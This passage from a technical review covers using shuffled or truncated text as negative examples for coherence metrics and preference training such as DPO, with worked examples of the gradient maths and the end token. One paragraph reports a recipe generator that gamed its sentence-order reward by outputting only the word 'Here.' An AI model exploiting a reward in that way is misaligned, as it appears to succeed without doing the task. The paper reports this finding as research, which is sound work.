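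They therefore damaged the plot and used a language model to generate the text. They reduced each human-written story to a few keywords per sentence, then reversed the usual order of two events, put a word next to its opposite, repeated keywords or inserted unrelated ones. They generated a story from each damaged plot with BART, a pretrained model they had fine-tuned to turn plots into stories. One of these stories begins "billy noticed that his buddy billy was out of gas", which is grammatical but odd. In a final step, called adversarial filtering, they generated six bad stories for each original and kept the three that were hardest for a classifier to distinguish from human writing.

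Researchers compared the kinds of negative example by training the same classifier on each and measuring how well its ranking of stories matched people's. They used RoBERTa for short stories and, for long ones, Longformer, a similar model that can read longer texts.

| Negatives used in training | Rank correlation, short stories | Rank correlation, long stories |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences swapped in | 0.10 | 0.12 |
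| Keywords replaced | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| UNION's four rules | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Damaged plots | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Damaged plots, filtered | 0.56 | 0.74 |

The damaged plots did best, although the gain on short stories was modest before filtering. The larger gain on long stories may come partly from the classifier learning to recognize machine writing, since a machine wrote all the plot-based negatives and people wrote all the positives. This shortcut would have helped on the test, where people wrote half the stories and GPT-2 wrote the other half. Ghazarian and colleagues suggest that the long machine-written stories were easy to tell apart. But filtering should weaken the shortcut, and it raised the correlation.

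The choice of classifier also mattered. Guan and Huang's model, retrained on negatives made by the four rules, reached correlations of 0.22 on the short stories and 0.19 on the long ones, less than half of those RoBERTa and Longformer achieved with the same kind of data. Ghazarian and colleagues' results on order are consistent with Guan and Huang's. On long stories, leaving out the reordered plots lowered the correlation from 0.71 to 0.65, the largest drop for any of their four kinds of damage.

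### Which kinds of incoherence do evaluators detect?

A bad story often has several faults, so agreement with human ratings doesn't show which ones an evaluator has detected. In *OpenMEVA*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) damaged human-written stories in one respect at a time and measured the correlation between each evaluator's scores and the labels "coherent" and "incoherent". The table compares UNION with a version of GPT-2 that was trained on ordinary stories and scored a text by its probability.

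| Fault | UNION, short | GPT-2, short | UNION, long | GPT-2, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated wording | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.23 | −0.05 |
| Repeated meaning | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Confused characters | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Violated common sense | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Inconsistency | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Unrelated content | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Wrong causal relation | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
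| Wrong order in time | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.18 |

UNION was trained on stories with their sentences in random order, yet it was slightly worse than GPT-2 at detecting causes and events in the wrong order, and much worse on long stories. The test was harder than an ordinary shuffle test because Guan and colleagues swapped only two events or replaced a word such as "after" with "before". But developers who train on full shuffles presumably hope the model will learn to follow a sequence of events, and UNION showed little sign of having learned this.

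UNION was more sensitive to typos than to any kind of incoherence in the table. When Guan and colleagues put typos into fewer than 2% of the words in short stories, its scores had a correlation of 0.60 with whether a copy was clean or misspelled.

UNION's scores had a correlation of 0.41 with human ratings across short stories by five generators, but only 0.10 to 0.32 among stories by any single generator. Part of the higher correlation must have come from telling strong generators from weak ones, which is little help to a developer who wants to rank several answers from the same model.

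### Damage as a test of metrics

Damaged text can also test a metric that was never trained on it. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022), He, Zhang and colleagues damaged human-written summaries, translations and encyclopedia paragraphs by increasing amounts. They measured damage as the number of edits needed to turn the original into the damaged copy, divided by the original's length. A metric passed if its score kept falling as the damage increased.

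Most metrics passed most of the tests. The striking failures were on truncation, which removed a growing share of the text from the end, and on switching random pairs of sentences. A metric counts as failing a test if it failed on at least one dataset.

| Metric | What it measures | Truncation | Sentence switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore, precision and F-measure | Similarity to a reference text | Fails | Passes |
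| BARTScore, precision, F-measure and faithfulness | Probability under BART, given a reference or source | Fails | Passes |
| BARTScore, recall | Probability of the reference, given the text | Passes | Fails in one version |
| COMET-QE | Quality, judged without a reference | Fails | Passes |
| UniEval, overall | Average of four quality scores | Fails | Passes |
| MAUVE with GPT-2 | Similarity of a set of texts to human-written ones | Fails | Fails |
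| MAUVE with RoBERTa | The same | Passes | Fails |
| MAUVE with ELECTRA | The same | Passes | Passes |

PRISM-QE, a translation metric, and two versions of ROUGE, an older measure of word overlap, also failed the truncation test.

Some of these failures follow from how the F-measure is calculated. Precision (*P*) is the share of a text that matches the reference, and recall (*R*) is the share of the reference that the text covers. The F-measure combines them as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Suppose a reference summary makes three points, and a three-sentence summary covers two of them and ends with a valid point that the reference lacks. Precision, recall and the F-measure are all 2/3. Cutting the last sentence raises precision to 1 and leaves recall at 2/3, so the F-measure rises to 0.8. He et al. observed something similar with BERTScore on news summaries, where the rise in precision cancelled out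 a fall in recall. They suspect that summaries of the same article tend to agree more at the beginning than at the end. They recommend reporting recall separately or giving it more weight.

MAUVE fails for a different reason. It represents each text by a model's internal state at the last token, and with GPT-2 that state mostly reflects the words just before it. Replacing ten tokens at the start of each text with random ones lowered the score by 1.3%, while doing the same at the end lowered it by 99.4%. When He and colleagues truncated the texts, the score dropped at the first level of damage and then stayed almost flat as they removed more. The metric evidently responded to the broken ending rather than the lost content.

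### Do newer judges penalize damaged answers?

Developers now mostly evaluate text with language-model judges or with reward models trained on human preferences. The language-model judge in Liu and colleagues' experiment easily detected shuffled sentences, but the judges in *Help Me Write a Story* largely missed deleted sentences. Neither experiment tested answers to questions that had been cut off partway through.

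*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence about reward models, since it did not test truncation or reordering. It applied ten other changes to prompts or responses, such as typos, translation and extra length, and measured whether each of 26 models became less confident about which response was better. On chat questions, replacing words with synonyms significantly reduced the confidence of 20 models, while lengthening the responses did so for only four. Because synonyms can weaken a preference, the score must depend partly on wording. A low score for a damaged answer therefore does not by itself show that a reward model has recognized missing content or a broken argument.

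Weaknesses in a reward model can also carry over to a generator trained with it. With each of ten reward models, Zang and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3 twice, once on clean data and once on data with these changes. The more vulnerable the reward model, the worse the generator trained on changed data did against the one trained on clean data, with a rank correlation of −0.88. They had chosen five reward models with low risk and five with high risk, which makes a strong correlation more likely, but the direction of the effect is plausible.

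### Rewarding a generator for sentence order

In *Discourse-Aware Neural Rewards for Coherent Text Generation*, Bosselut, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2018) used sentence order to train an early generator, which wrote recipes from a title and a list of ingredients. Their negative example was the original recipe with its sentences in reverse order. They first trained a second network, the teacher, to represent a recipe as a vector. The teacher treated each sentence as an unordered bag of words, so only the order of sentences mattered. Its loss was the cosine similarity between the vectors of the original and reversed recipes, so training pushed the two vectors apart.

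The generator then received the reward

$$r(S') = \cos\big(f(S'), f(\overrightarrow{S})\big) - \cos\big(f(S'), f(\overleftarrow{S})\big),$$

where *S*′ is the generated recipe and the arrows mark the forward and reversed versions of the original. During training, the generator compared a randomly sampled recipe with the one that it would write by always choosing the likeliest next word. If the sample earned a higher reward, training made it more probable.

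When trained on the reward alone, the model soon learned to exploit it. For chili grits, it generated a recipe consisting only of the word "Here." A one-word recipe has no sentences out of order, and the reward did not require a complete recipe. Bosselut and colleagues fixed this by adding ordinary next-word training to the loss, weighted 0.03 against 0.97 for the reward.

Rewarding the order of the whole recipe gave worse word overlap with the originals than ordinary training. Scoring windows of three to six sentences and giving each sentence its own reward worked better. When this second method was combined with a reward for word overlap, human judges preferred the order of actions in its recipes to that in the ordinary model's by 45% to 38%, with the rest tied. Judges were evenly split, at 40% to 41%, when they compared it with a model trained with a reward for word overlap alone, so the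 order reward may have made little difference to the order that readers perceived.

### Learned critics and wrong endings

Reversal is only one of many bad orders, as Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Coherent and Cohesive Long-form Text Generation*, pointed out. Their generator read the first five sentences of a hotel or restaurant review and wrote the next five. One critic scored how well the two halves fitted together, and another scored neighbouring sentences. For the first critic, a batch of *B* reviews gave each true continuation 2*B* − 1 negatives:

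- *B* − 1 were continuations from other reviews.
- One was the true continuation with its sentences shuffled.
- *B* − 1 were continuations from other reviews, also shuffled.

The critic's loss was

$$\max\big(0,\; 0.2 - D(S,T) + \overline{D}(S,\tilde T)\big),$$

where *D* is the critic's score, *S* the opening, *T* the true continuation and the last term a weighted average over the negatives. In a batch of 32, only one of the 63 negatives would be the right text in the wrong order. The average gives higher-scoring negatives more weight, but not enough to change this much. If the shuffled copy scored 0.37 and the others −0.20, roughly the scores in one of the paper's examples, it would carry about 5% of the weight. The critic could therefore reduce most of its loss by checking whether the two halves described the same place.

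The generator's reward was the critic's score for its text minus the average score of the negatives. Cho and colleagues used a plain average because the best negative might be a very good continuation, and so a false negative. Human judges found the resulting text more coherent than the ordinary generator's in 37% of comparisons and less coherent in 32%, with no preference in the rest. The gain for cohesion was similar, at 36% to 31%. These gains are small, and because the final model used both critics, the effect of the shuffled copies can't be isolated from these results.

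Son, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Write with Coherence from Negative Examples*, didn't shuffle or truncate anything. Their negatives were wrong endings from two multiple-choice datasets, or endings from other stories where the training data had no wrong ones. The set-up is otherwise close to preference training, with one context, a good continuation and a bad one. Their loss was

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{CE} + \max\big(0,\; 1 + d(a,\text{pos}) - d(a,\text{neg})\big).$$

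CE is the ordinary next-word loss, and λ sets its weight. The vector *a* represents the context followed by the model's continuation, while "pos" and "neg" represent the context followed by the good and bad endings. Minimizing the loss moves the model's continuation towards the good ending and away from the bad one. Because the distance *d* lies between 0 and 1, the second term reaches zero only if the continuation matches the good ending and is as far as possible from the bad one. A DPO pair, by comparison, loses most of its effect once the margin is large.

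In a survey of 107 people, respondents preferred these continuations on both datasets to those of a model with ordinary training. They also preferred them to those of a model trained to avoid repeated phrases. But the examples suggest that the model learned to stay on topic more than to make sense. After a passage about a woman dealing cards, it wrote "she puts the cards in the cards". Half of the respondents preferred this, and none preferred the rival continuation, in which the woman plays a guitar and sings.

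All three groups of researchers kept the ordinary next-word prediction term in the loss, so their generators continued to learn from good text while learning to avoid bad text. The standard DPO loss has no such term.

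## What does a truncated answer teach as the rejected response?

When the rejected response is only the opening of the chosen one, DPO makes the missing text more likely. If an end token follows the cut, DPO also makes the model less likely to stop there. How much a model learns about finishing its answers depends on where the cut falls and how much text is missing. Developers have reported gains from training with truncated answers, but no experiment has yet shown that this training teaches a model to recognize an unfinished answer.

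### What remains after the opening cancels

Suppose the chosen response has *T* tokens and then an end token, and the rejected response has the first *k* of those tokens and then an end token. Let *r*ₜ be the log-ratio of the token at position *t*, and let *e*ₜ be the log-ratio of an end token placed right after position *t*. The DPO margin is then

$$\beta\Big[\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t + e_T\Big) - \Big(\sum_{t=1}^{k} r_t + e_k\Big)\Big] = \beta\Big[\sum_{t=k+1}^{T} r_t + e_T - e_k\Big].$$

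The first *k* tokens appear in both responses with the same text before them, so their log-ratios cancel exactly. If the kettle answer stops after s4, the remaining terms are the log-ratios of s5 and the end token after it, minus the log-ratio of the end token after s4.

Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TAB-PO*, derive the same cancellation for the gradient, including when one response ends before the other. They point out as a drawback that the pair provides no signal to raise the probability of an opening when it is low. Training may still change that probability, because the same parameters produce every token, but nothing in the pair corrects a decrease.

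At the cut after s4, the chosen answer continues with "Do" and the rejected one stops with the end token. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. At this position, the gradient raises the score of "Do" and lowers the score of the end token by the same amount.

If no end token follows the cut, the term −*e*ₖ disappears. The loss then doesn't directly lower any token's probability, and the pair amounts to ordinary next-word training on the missing text, with a weight that shrinks as the margin grows. Stopping at the cut still becomes a little less likely, because raising the probability of "Do" lowers the probability of every other token, including the end token.

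Yue, Zhang and Jin (*Less is More*, 2024) found this side effect in the ordinary training of image-description models. Whenever the training text continued past a point where the model might have stopped, the loss lowered the end token's probability. They then left the end token out of the loss calculation everywhere except at the true end of a text. Further training with this change shortened the captions of one model, LLaVA-1.5, by about a fifth, while the share of objects in the images that the captions mentioned fell only from 77.1% to 75.7%.

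A developer can easily create the wrong kind of truncated negative by accident. An answer that hit a length limit has no end token, but a data pipeline may add one to every response.

### A long tail can outweigh the end token

The margin combines the log-ratios of all the missing tokens with just one term for stopping at the cut. Sentence s5 has about 14 tokens. If training makes each of them 5% more likely, together they add 0.68 to the margin. Halving the probability of stopping after s4, from 0.20 to 0.10, adds 0.69. If the missing tail had 200 tokens, making each one only 0.35% more likely would also add 0.69.

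The pair's effect on when the model stops also depends on β. With β at 0.1, halving the probability of the early end token adds only 0.07 to the margin and lowers the pair's weight in the gradient from 0.50 to 0.48. The pair has little further effect once the margin reaches 4, which requires the log-ratios to add up to 40. A 200-token tail can reach that total if each token becomes 22% more likely, with no change in when the model stops. Without the tail's contribution, the early end token would have to become more than 10¹⁷ times less likely. With β at 5, halving the early end token's probability adds 3.5 to the margin and lowers the weight to 0.03.

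If the model generated the answer itself, it probably already gave many of the tail's tokens a probability near 1, so training has less room to raise them. More of the margin then has to come from the end tokens.

Training may even make the final end token less likely, because the margin can rise anyway. Suppose the log-ratios of s5 rise by 2.0 in total, while the chance of stopping after s5 falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The bracket in the formula still grows by 1.3, although the model is now more likely to keep writing after a complete answer. Fodeh and colleagues counter such drops by adding ordinary next-word training on preferred tokens whose probability under the model is too low. A developer using truncated negatives could do the same for the final end token.

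### Where should the cut fall?

When the rejected response is cut mid-sentence, the pair teaches the model very little about stopping and mostly teaches it the wording of the tail. After "pour the liquid away and boil", a competent model might stop once in 100,000 times. Halving that probability contributes the same 0.69 as before, because the loss depends on ratios, but it prevents only one broken answer in 200,000.

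A model may realistically stop at a sentence boundary, and a small change in its chance of stopping there can have a large effect on answer length. Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of stopping after every sentence, so its answers average 1/*p* sentences. If training lowers *p* from 0.10 to 0.05, the average grows from 10 sentences to 20, and the share of answers with more than 20 sentences rises from 12% to 36%.

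The table shows a hypothetical model before training and after two possible changes. Before training, its chance of stopping doesn't depend on whether the answer is complete. A better model would rarely stop after s1 to s4 and would usually stop after s5. The selective change halves the chance of stopping after each of the first four sentences, and the general change halves it after all five. Percentages are rounded.

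| | Chance of stopping after each of s1–s4 | Chance of stopping after s5 | Stops too early | Stops after s5 | Runs on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10 | 0.90 | 34% | 59% | 7% |
| Selective change | 0.05 | 0.90 | 19% | 73% | 8% |
| General change | 0.05 | 0.45 | 19% | 37% | 45% |

Both changes prevent the same number of early stops, but the general one causes almost half of the answers to run on.

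### "Not finished yet" or just "continue"?

The DPO margin favours the selective change. When the rejected response is cut after s4, the end-token terms add 0.69 to the margin for the selective change. They add nothing for the general change, because the drop in end-token probability after s5 cancels the drop after s4.

A model can do nearly as well by lowering the end token's raw score by the same amount everywhere, which makes it continue more often whatever the question. If this halves the odds of stopping, a probability of 0.10 falls to 0.053, but one of 0.90 falls only to 0.82. The end-token terms then contribute 0.55, most of what the selective change would contribute.

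Adding pairs that teach the opposite would make this shortcut less effective. Suppose the training data also includes the kettle question without its second half, with s1 to s4 as the chosen answer and all five sentences as the rejected one. A general bias against stopping would raise the margin on the original pair but lower it on this one, so the model has to check the answer against the question to do well on both.

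Fodeh and colleagues created both kinds of error in their work on extracting structured records from text, with some rejected outputs lacking a record and others containing a spurious one. But they tested each kind separately, as a replacement for outputs with a wrong label, so their results don't show whether the two would work better together. On one of their two datasets, missing records raised the F1 score for finding text spans by 1.2 points, while one of the two labelling scores rose by 0.3 points and the other fell by 0.3. Spurious records lowered all three scores slightly.

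There is good evidence that a model can have the information it needs to judge completeness. Yue and colleagues measured LLaVA-1.5's end-token probability after each full stop in a caption. It rose as the caption went on, which might only mean that the model had learned the usual length. They therefore changed what the model saw without changing the caption's length:

- Adding noise to the image, which left less to describe, made stopping more likely.
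- Adding a second, unrelated image made stopping less likely.
- Hiding the first 30 tokens of the caption from the model also made stopping less likely.

The model was evidently comparing its text with the image. For a written answer, it would have to compare its text with the question instead. Truncated negatives could strengthen this kind of comparison, but they could also weaken it if continuing is always the preferred choice in the training data.

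Getting a model to stop later does not necessarily make its answers more complete. In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, Lee (2026) studied versions of LLaVA-1.5 trained on preference pairs to reduce invented objects. Three of them also mentioned fewer of the objects actually in the image, 65% to 68% compared with 80.5% for the original model, although their captions stayed long. When Lee lowered the end token's score during generation, the captions grew but recovered only 2% to 9% of the lost coverage, and 94% to 96% of the added mentions repeated kinds of object the caption had already named.

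The captioning models that Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva trained to stop later did describe more of the image. The results probably differ because these models' captions were short to begin with and left more to mention. Lee's models already wrote 75 to 93 words on average.

Stopping later can also introduce errors. Lee made the original LLaVA-1.5 stop earlier, without any training, and this alone reproduced 58% to 86% of the three models' reduction in invented objects. Truncated negatives encourage a model to stop later, so a developer who uses many of them should check for invented content as well as missing content.

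### What happened when developers tried it?

The random cuts of Feng and colleagues, each followed by an end token, are the clearest example of truncation by rule. Their loss is like DPO's but compares one good response with several negatives at once. Their main training set for this purpose was half of Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 instructions with human-written responses. Each response had 11 negatives:

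- Three were truncated copies.
- Three were responses to other prompts.
- Five were copies in which the model had resampled 15% of the tokens.

GPT-3.5 then compared the trained model's answers with human-written ones. It chose OpenLlama-3B's answers 57.6% of the time, compared with 52.2% after the same amount of ordinary training. The figure rose to 60.8% when the loss also ranked the negatives by their similarity to the good response. Ranking may help with false negatives, since a copy missing only its last few words will usually rank above one cut off after a few words. For GPT2-XL, an older model, the mixture with ranking scored 47.6%, barely above the 47.1% for ordinary training.

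These results don't show how much the truncated copies contributed. In a separate comparison, Feng and colleagues trained OpenLlama-3B with four negatives per response, all of the same kind. Truncated copies did about as well as responses to other prompts, and both did slightly better than resampled tokens. With 1,000 test answers per model, each win rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the slight difference may be noise.

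Truncated copies and responses to other prompts did equally well, which is surprising because truncated copies are relevant but unfinished, while responses to other prompts are usually complete but irrelevant. Perhaps much of the benefit came from contrasting a good response with almost anything worse. GPT-3.5 gave only an overall verdict, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the truncated copies made answers more complete.

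Vajda, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2025) measured completeness in *Improving LLMs for Machine Translation Using Synthetic Preference Data*. They wanted to improve GaMS-9B-Instruct, a Slovene model that sometimes translated only part of an article. They suspected it had learned to give short replies because its earlier translation training consisted of single sentences. They had this model and another translate the same English articles. If one translation was complete and the other had less than half as many characters as the source, they used the short one as the rejected response. Roughly 1,000 of the 35,000 or so pairs (3%) were of this kind.

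After DPO, the share of truncated translations on new articles fell from 3.5% to 0.2%. The truncated pairs targeted this fault, but Vajda and colleagues didn't train a version without them, so the pairs may not have caused the drop. The other 97% of the data also had whole-article translations as chosen responses, which may have been enough to stop the model from ending translations early. In the largest group of those other pairs, an automatic quality metric from the COMET family ranked the translations. That group may not have taught the model much about completeness, since a related metric failed the truncation test that He and colleagues ran.

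Their truncated translations also differed from Feng and colleagues' copies in two ways that probably matter. First, a model had produced each truncation by itself, so it was a mistake that models really make. Second, the chosen translation came from a different model, so the openings usually differed and did not cancel, which let DPO change the wording of the whole translation as well as its ending. Truncation is also unusually easy to spot in translation, because the source text gives a good idea of the right length. A limit of 50% still misses a translation that lacks only its last paragraph.

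In *Self-supervised Preference Optimization*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) deleted content from responses but did not use the shortened versions as rejected responses. They extracted key phrases from a response and removed between one and five of them. A small classifier attached to the language model then predicted how many were missing, and they added its loss to the DPO loss with a weight of 0.1. They wanted to teach the model degrees of quality, whereas an ordinary preference pair shows only which response is better.

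They tested this with LLaMA-7B on summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged how often the model's summary was better than a reference summary.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO alone | 81.0% |
| With random content removed | 81.6% |
| With key phrases removed | 83.6% |

What the program removed mattered more than the removal itself. Even the method of finding key phrases made a difference, and one of the three that Li and colleagues tried reduced the win rate to 80.8%. A random cut resembles random removal in that it takes whatever comes last. The truncated answer is clearly worse if it loses the second half of an explanation, but it may be just as good if it loses only an offer of further help.

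Li and colleagues also scored the shortened responses with reward models. Removing key phrases lowered the scores of responses people had preferred but raised the scores of those they had rejected, presumably because it removed some of what made them bad. Truncating a poor answer can therefore improve it, so developers should make truncated negatives only from answers that are good throughout.

### End tokens in reward models and reinforcement learning

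A reward model learns something different from the same truncated pair because it gives each whole response a single score. To increase the margin, it has to use some difference between the two texts, which could be the missing content, the length or the lack of a closing phrase. It can't increase the margin by making the missing words more likely.

The end token matters here too. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced an early OpenAI project that trained models to summarize Reddit posts. They took the reward model's score from its output at the end token, the only position that training affected. Its outputs at other positions were almost always negative and weren't valid scores, so a response without an end token had no defined score. They suspect that OpenAI's original code gave such responses a fixed reward of −1.

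They also warn against a common shortcut in training code, using the end token as padding (the filler that makes all texts in a batch equally long). Training ignores padding, so it also ignores the real end of each text, and the model often fails to learn to stop. The same mistake in DPO would remove both *e*ₖ and *e*_T from the margin, so truncated negatives would teach the model nothing directly about stopping.

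Developers who use reinforcement learning meet truncated responses all the time, because generation has to stop at some maximum length. Punishing these responses has the opposite effect of a truncated negative with an end token. The model never chose to stop, so the punishment teaches it to finish sooner, while the truncated negative teaches it to continue. Developers have handled such responses in several ways:

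- *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer agents, gives every attempt that does not reach its stopping condition a reward of −0.5.
- DAPO, a method for training reasoning models, leaves truncated responses out of the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a penalty would also fall on the correct tokens before the cut. It describes a gentler alternative as well, a penalty that grows as a response approaches the limit.
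- *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that it was better to keep the penalty. About 40% of responses exceeded the limit at the start of one run. Penalizing them led the model to use fewer tokens and did not prevent it from improving later, when the limit was higher.

The concern that negative examples penalize correct tokens applies less to truncated negatives in DPO. If the rejected response is an exact opening of the chosen one, the terms for their shared tokens cancel in the loss. In reinforcement learning, the model's other attempts at the same question usually have different wording, so the penalty on the truncated answer's correct tokens doesn't cancel this way.

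### DPO can weaken stopping even without truncated negatives

Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) found in *TD-DPO* that DPO damaged a model's ability to end its replies, although none of their rejected replies was a truncated copy. They were training the model to talk with autistic children as a therapist would. It tended to praise wrong answers or follow the child off topic, so they made 912 preference pairs in which the better reply differed from the worse one by as few edits as possible.

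DPO largely fixed this fault. For the model built on Qwen2.5-7B, the share of replies without the fault rose from 58% to 87%, as judged by GPT-4.1. But the replies also became longer and more repetitive.

| Replies to children's errors and evasions | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 9.54 | 17.76 |
| Replies of 30 tokens or more | 2.2% | 10.4% |
| Repeated four-word sequences | 1.0% | 4.1% |

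To find the reason, Lai and colleagues gave the model a complete reference reply and measured the probability of an end token, which was much lower after DPO. They then let the model continue for 16 more tokens, and the probability mostly stayed below its earlier level. The model had become less likely to stop at the right place or soon after it.

The chosen replies in the training pairs averaged about 16 characters, compared with 13 for the rejected ones. This difference may have contributed, but Lai and colleagues did not test it separately. The average length stayed at 7.94 tokens with SimPO, a related method whose loss divides by length.

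Their own solution doubles the weight of tokens in the rejected reply that differ from the chosen reply and halves the weight of tokens that the two replies share. This brought the average length down to 7.75 tokens and restored most of the end token's probability, while 92% of replies avoided the original fault.

The end token may explain part of the improvement. If it counts as shared, the chosen reply raises its probability with full weight, while the rejected reply lowers it with half weight. Applying the weights to the chosen reply alone would reverse this imbalance, and replies in that version averaged 17.16 tokens, compared with 11.00 when the weights applied to both replies. However, plain DPO gives both end tokens equal weight and still produced the longest replies, so something else must have played a role. Lai and colleagues found that plain DPO also changed the probabilities of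 shared tokens more than their method did.

This is a single study of very short Chinese replies, and longer answers may behave differently. Still, a developer who adds truncated negatives to ordinary DPO could be lowering the end token's probability in a model that already stops too late. The remedy would also work differently on such pairs. Suppose the shared opening counts half in the rejected response and the end token after the cut, as a difference, counts double. The margin becomes

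$$\beta\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{k} r_t + \sum_{t=k+1}^{T} r_t + e_T - 2e_k\Big].$$

The opening no longer cancels completely, so training would make it more likely. But the pressure against stopping at the cut would double, so it would be more important to include other pairs in which stopping early is right. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) uses a different technique for a different purpose. It cuts both responses in a pair, so neither is the complete version of the other.

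## What does a reordered answer teach as the rejected response?

A shuffled copy has the same sentences as the original, so anything that makes a sentence more likely wherever it appears cancels out of the DPO margin, leaving only how much each sentence depends on the text before it. That is close to what a developer wants to teach, but a model may get most of the margin from a few words, such as "Then" at the start of an answer. I found no DPO experiments that used sentence-shuffled answers as the rejected responses. The closest evidence comes from video descriptions and from reinforcement learning on logic puzzles and number games.

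### What cancels and what remains

Let ρ(*s* | *c*) be the log-ratio of a whole sentence *s* when it follows the text *c*, which includes the question. In the chosen answer, sentence *s*ᵢ follows the text *c*ᵢ, and in the shuffled copy it follows some other text, *c̃*ᵢ. If *e* and *ẽ* are the log-ratios of the end token after the two versions, the margin for an answer of *n* sentences is

$$\beta\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\rho(s_i \mid c_i) - \rho(s_i \mid \tilde c_i)\big) + e - \tilde e\Big].$$

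Every sentence appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If training makes s4 of the kettle answer 20% more likely in every context, both of its terms rise by 0.18 and the margin stays the same. If training doubles the probability of s4 after s3 but leaves its probability as an opening sentence unchanged, the difference between the two terms grows by 0.69. Halving only its probability as an opening sentence has the same effect, so both changes lower the loss equally.

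If the model just becomes less likely to stop, the effects on the two end tokens also cancel. A shuffled pair therefore doesn't directly encourage longer answers, whereas a truncated negative with an end token does.

If the shuffled copy keeps the original's opening sentences in place, those sentences cancel out of the DPO loss, as the shared opening does in a truncated pair. Developers can use this to choose which part of the response DPO trains on. *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026) describes pairs in which both responses contain the same written-out reasoning, so that DPO acts only on the dialogue that follows. Similarly, a developer can always keep the first sentence in place so that a model can't tell the two responses apart by their opening words. In a five-sentence answer, this still leaves 23 ways to reorder the other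 four sentences.

A signal that isolates order may be useful. In *Reasoning or Fluency?*, Kim and Kim (2026) had models write ten solutions to each problem and picked the one with the highest confidence, using measures such as average log-probability. When they shuffled the steps of every solution before measuring confidence, the accuracy of the picks fell by less than one point on average, although single results moved by up to eight points. A model's probabilities for different answers therefore seem to depend mostly on qualities that survive shuffling, such as fluent sentences. An answer and its shuffled copy largely share those qualities, so the main difference between them is order.

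However, the DPO margin starts at zero even if the model already assigns a much higher probability to the original order, because the margin measures only the change from the reference model. Laban and colleagues found that even GPT-2 usually assigns the original order a higher probability than a shuffled one.

### Where the signal falls in the kettle answer

The shuffled kettle answer runs s4, s1, s5, s3, s2. A reader would get confused in several places, and a language model might assign low probability to some of the words there.

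| Words in the shuffled copy | What is wrong | What a model could learn |
|---|---|---|
| "Then", at the start | Nothing has happened yet | Answers don't begin with "Then" |
| "the liquid" (s4) | No liquid has come up | Introduce a thing before calling it "the" |
| "Do this" (s5, after s1) | "This" now means filling the kettle | Give the whole procedure before saying how often to repeat it |
| "that time" (s3, after s5) | It now seems to mean two months | Mention a period before referring back to it |
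| End token after s2 | The vinegar is still in the kettle | Don't stop before the last step |

The words that most confuse a reader aren't necessarily the ones to which a model assigns the lowest probability. "During that time" is a natural phrase after a sentence about months, even though here it falsely implies that the acid needs two months.

The first words of a misplaced sentence probably matter out of proportion to their number. Jiang and colleagues looked at token probabilities inside the faulty passages of rejected responses. The first token of a passage was typically improbable, and the later ones were much more probable because they fitted what had just come before. Those responses weren't shuffled, but a misplaced sentence should behave similarly. After "Then pour the liquid", the word "away" is probable whether or not the sentence is in its original place.

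Improbable tokens also have a larger effect on training. If a token has probability *p*, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to its own raw score is 1 − *p*, so the gradient for a token with probability 0.99 is about a hundredth of that for a very improbable one. As with a mid-sentence cut, training can widen the margin by making a rare mistake, such as opening with "Then", even rarer, while barely changing the answers people see.

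Pronouns offer a similar shortcut. *Analyzing Neural Discourse Coherence Models* (2020) made incoherent examples by swapping the two sentences in pairs taken from short stories. About 70% of the second sentences began with a pronoun, so most of the swapped pairs opened with a "he", "she" or "they" that referred to nobody. A model could identify many of the swapped pairs from the first word.

The problem is worse with numbered lists. If the kettle answer were a list from 1 to 5 and a program moved each number along with its sentence, the shuffled copy would be numbered 4, 1, 5, 3, 2. A model could build a large margin just by using the fact that lists count up from 1, which it surely knew already. Renumbering the steps after shuffling removes this clue. Connectives and pronouns are harder to fix because a program has to rewrite the sentences.

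### How far from the original order?

Kendall's τ (tau), which the statistician Maurice Kendall proposed in 1938, measures how far a shuffled order is from the original. Take every pair of sentences and check whether the two are still in their original relative order. If *C* pairs are and *D* pairs are not, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

A five-sentence answer has ten pairs of sentences. Swapping two neighbouring sentences reverses one pair, so Kendall's τ is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Reversing the whole answer reverses all ten pairs, so τ is −1. The average τ over random orders is 0.

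| Order | Reversed pairs | τ | Original joins kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| s2, s1, s3, s4, s5 | 1 | 0.8 | 2 of 4 |
| s2, s1, s4, s3, s5 | 2 | 0.6 | 0 of 4 |
| s2, s3, s4, s5, s1 | 4 | 0.2 | 3 of 4 |
| s4, s1, s5, s3, s2 | 6 | −0.2 | 0 of 4 |
| s5, s4, s3, s2, s1 | 10 | −1 | 0 of 4 |

The last column counts how many sentences still come directly after their original predecessor. This count can rank reorderings differently from τ. Moving s1 to the end lowers τ to 0.2, but most sentences still follow their original predecessor. After two small swaps, τ is higher, at 0.6, but no sentence does. Since a sentence's probability usually depends a good deal on the sentence just before it, the two small swaps may well give DPO a stronger training signal.

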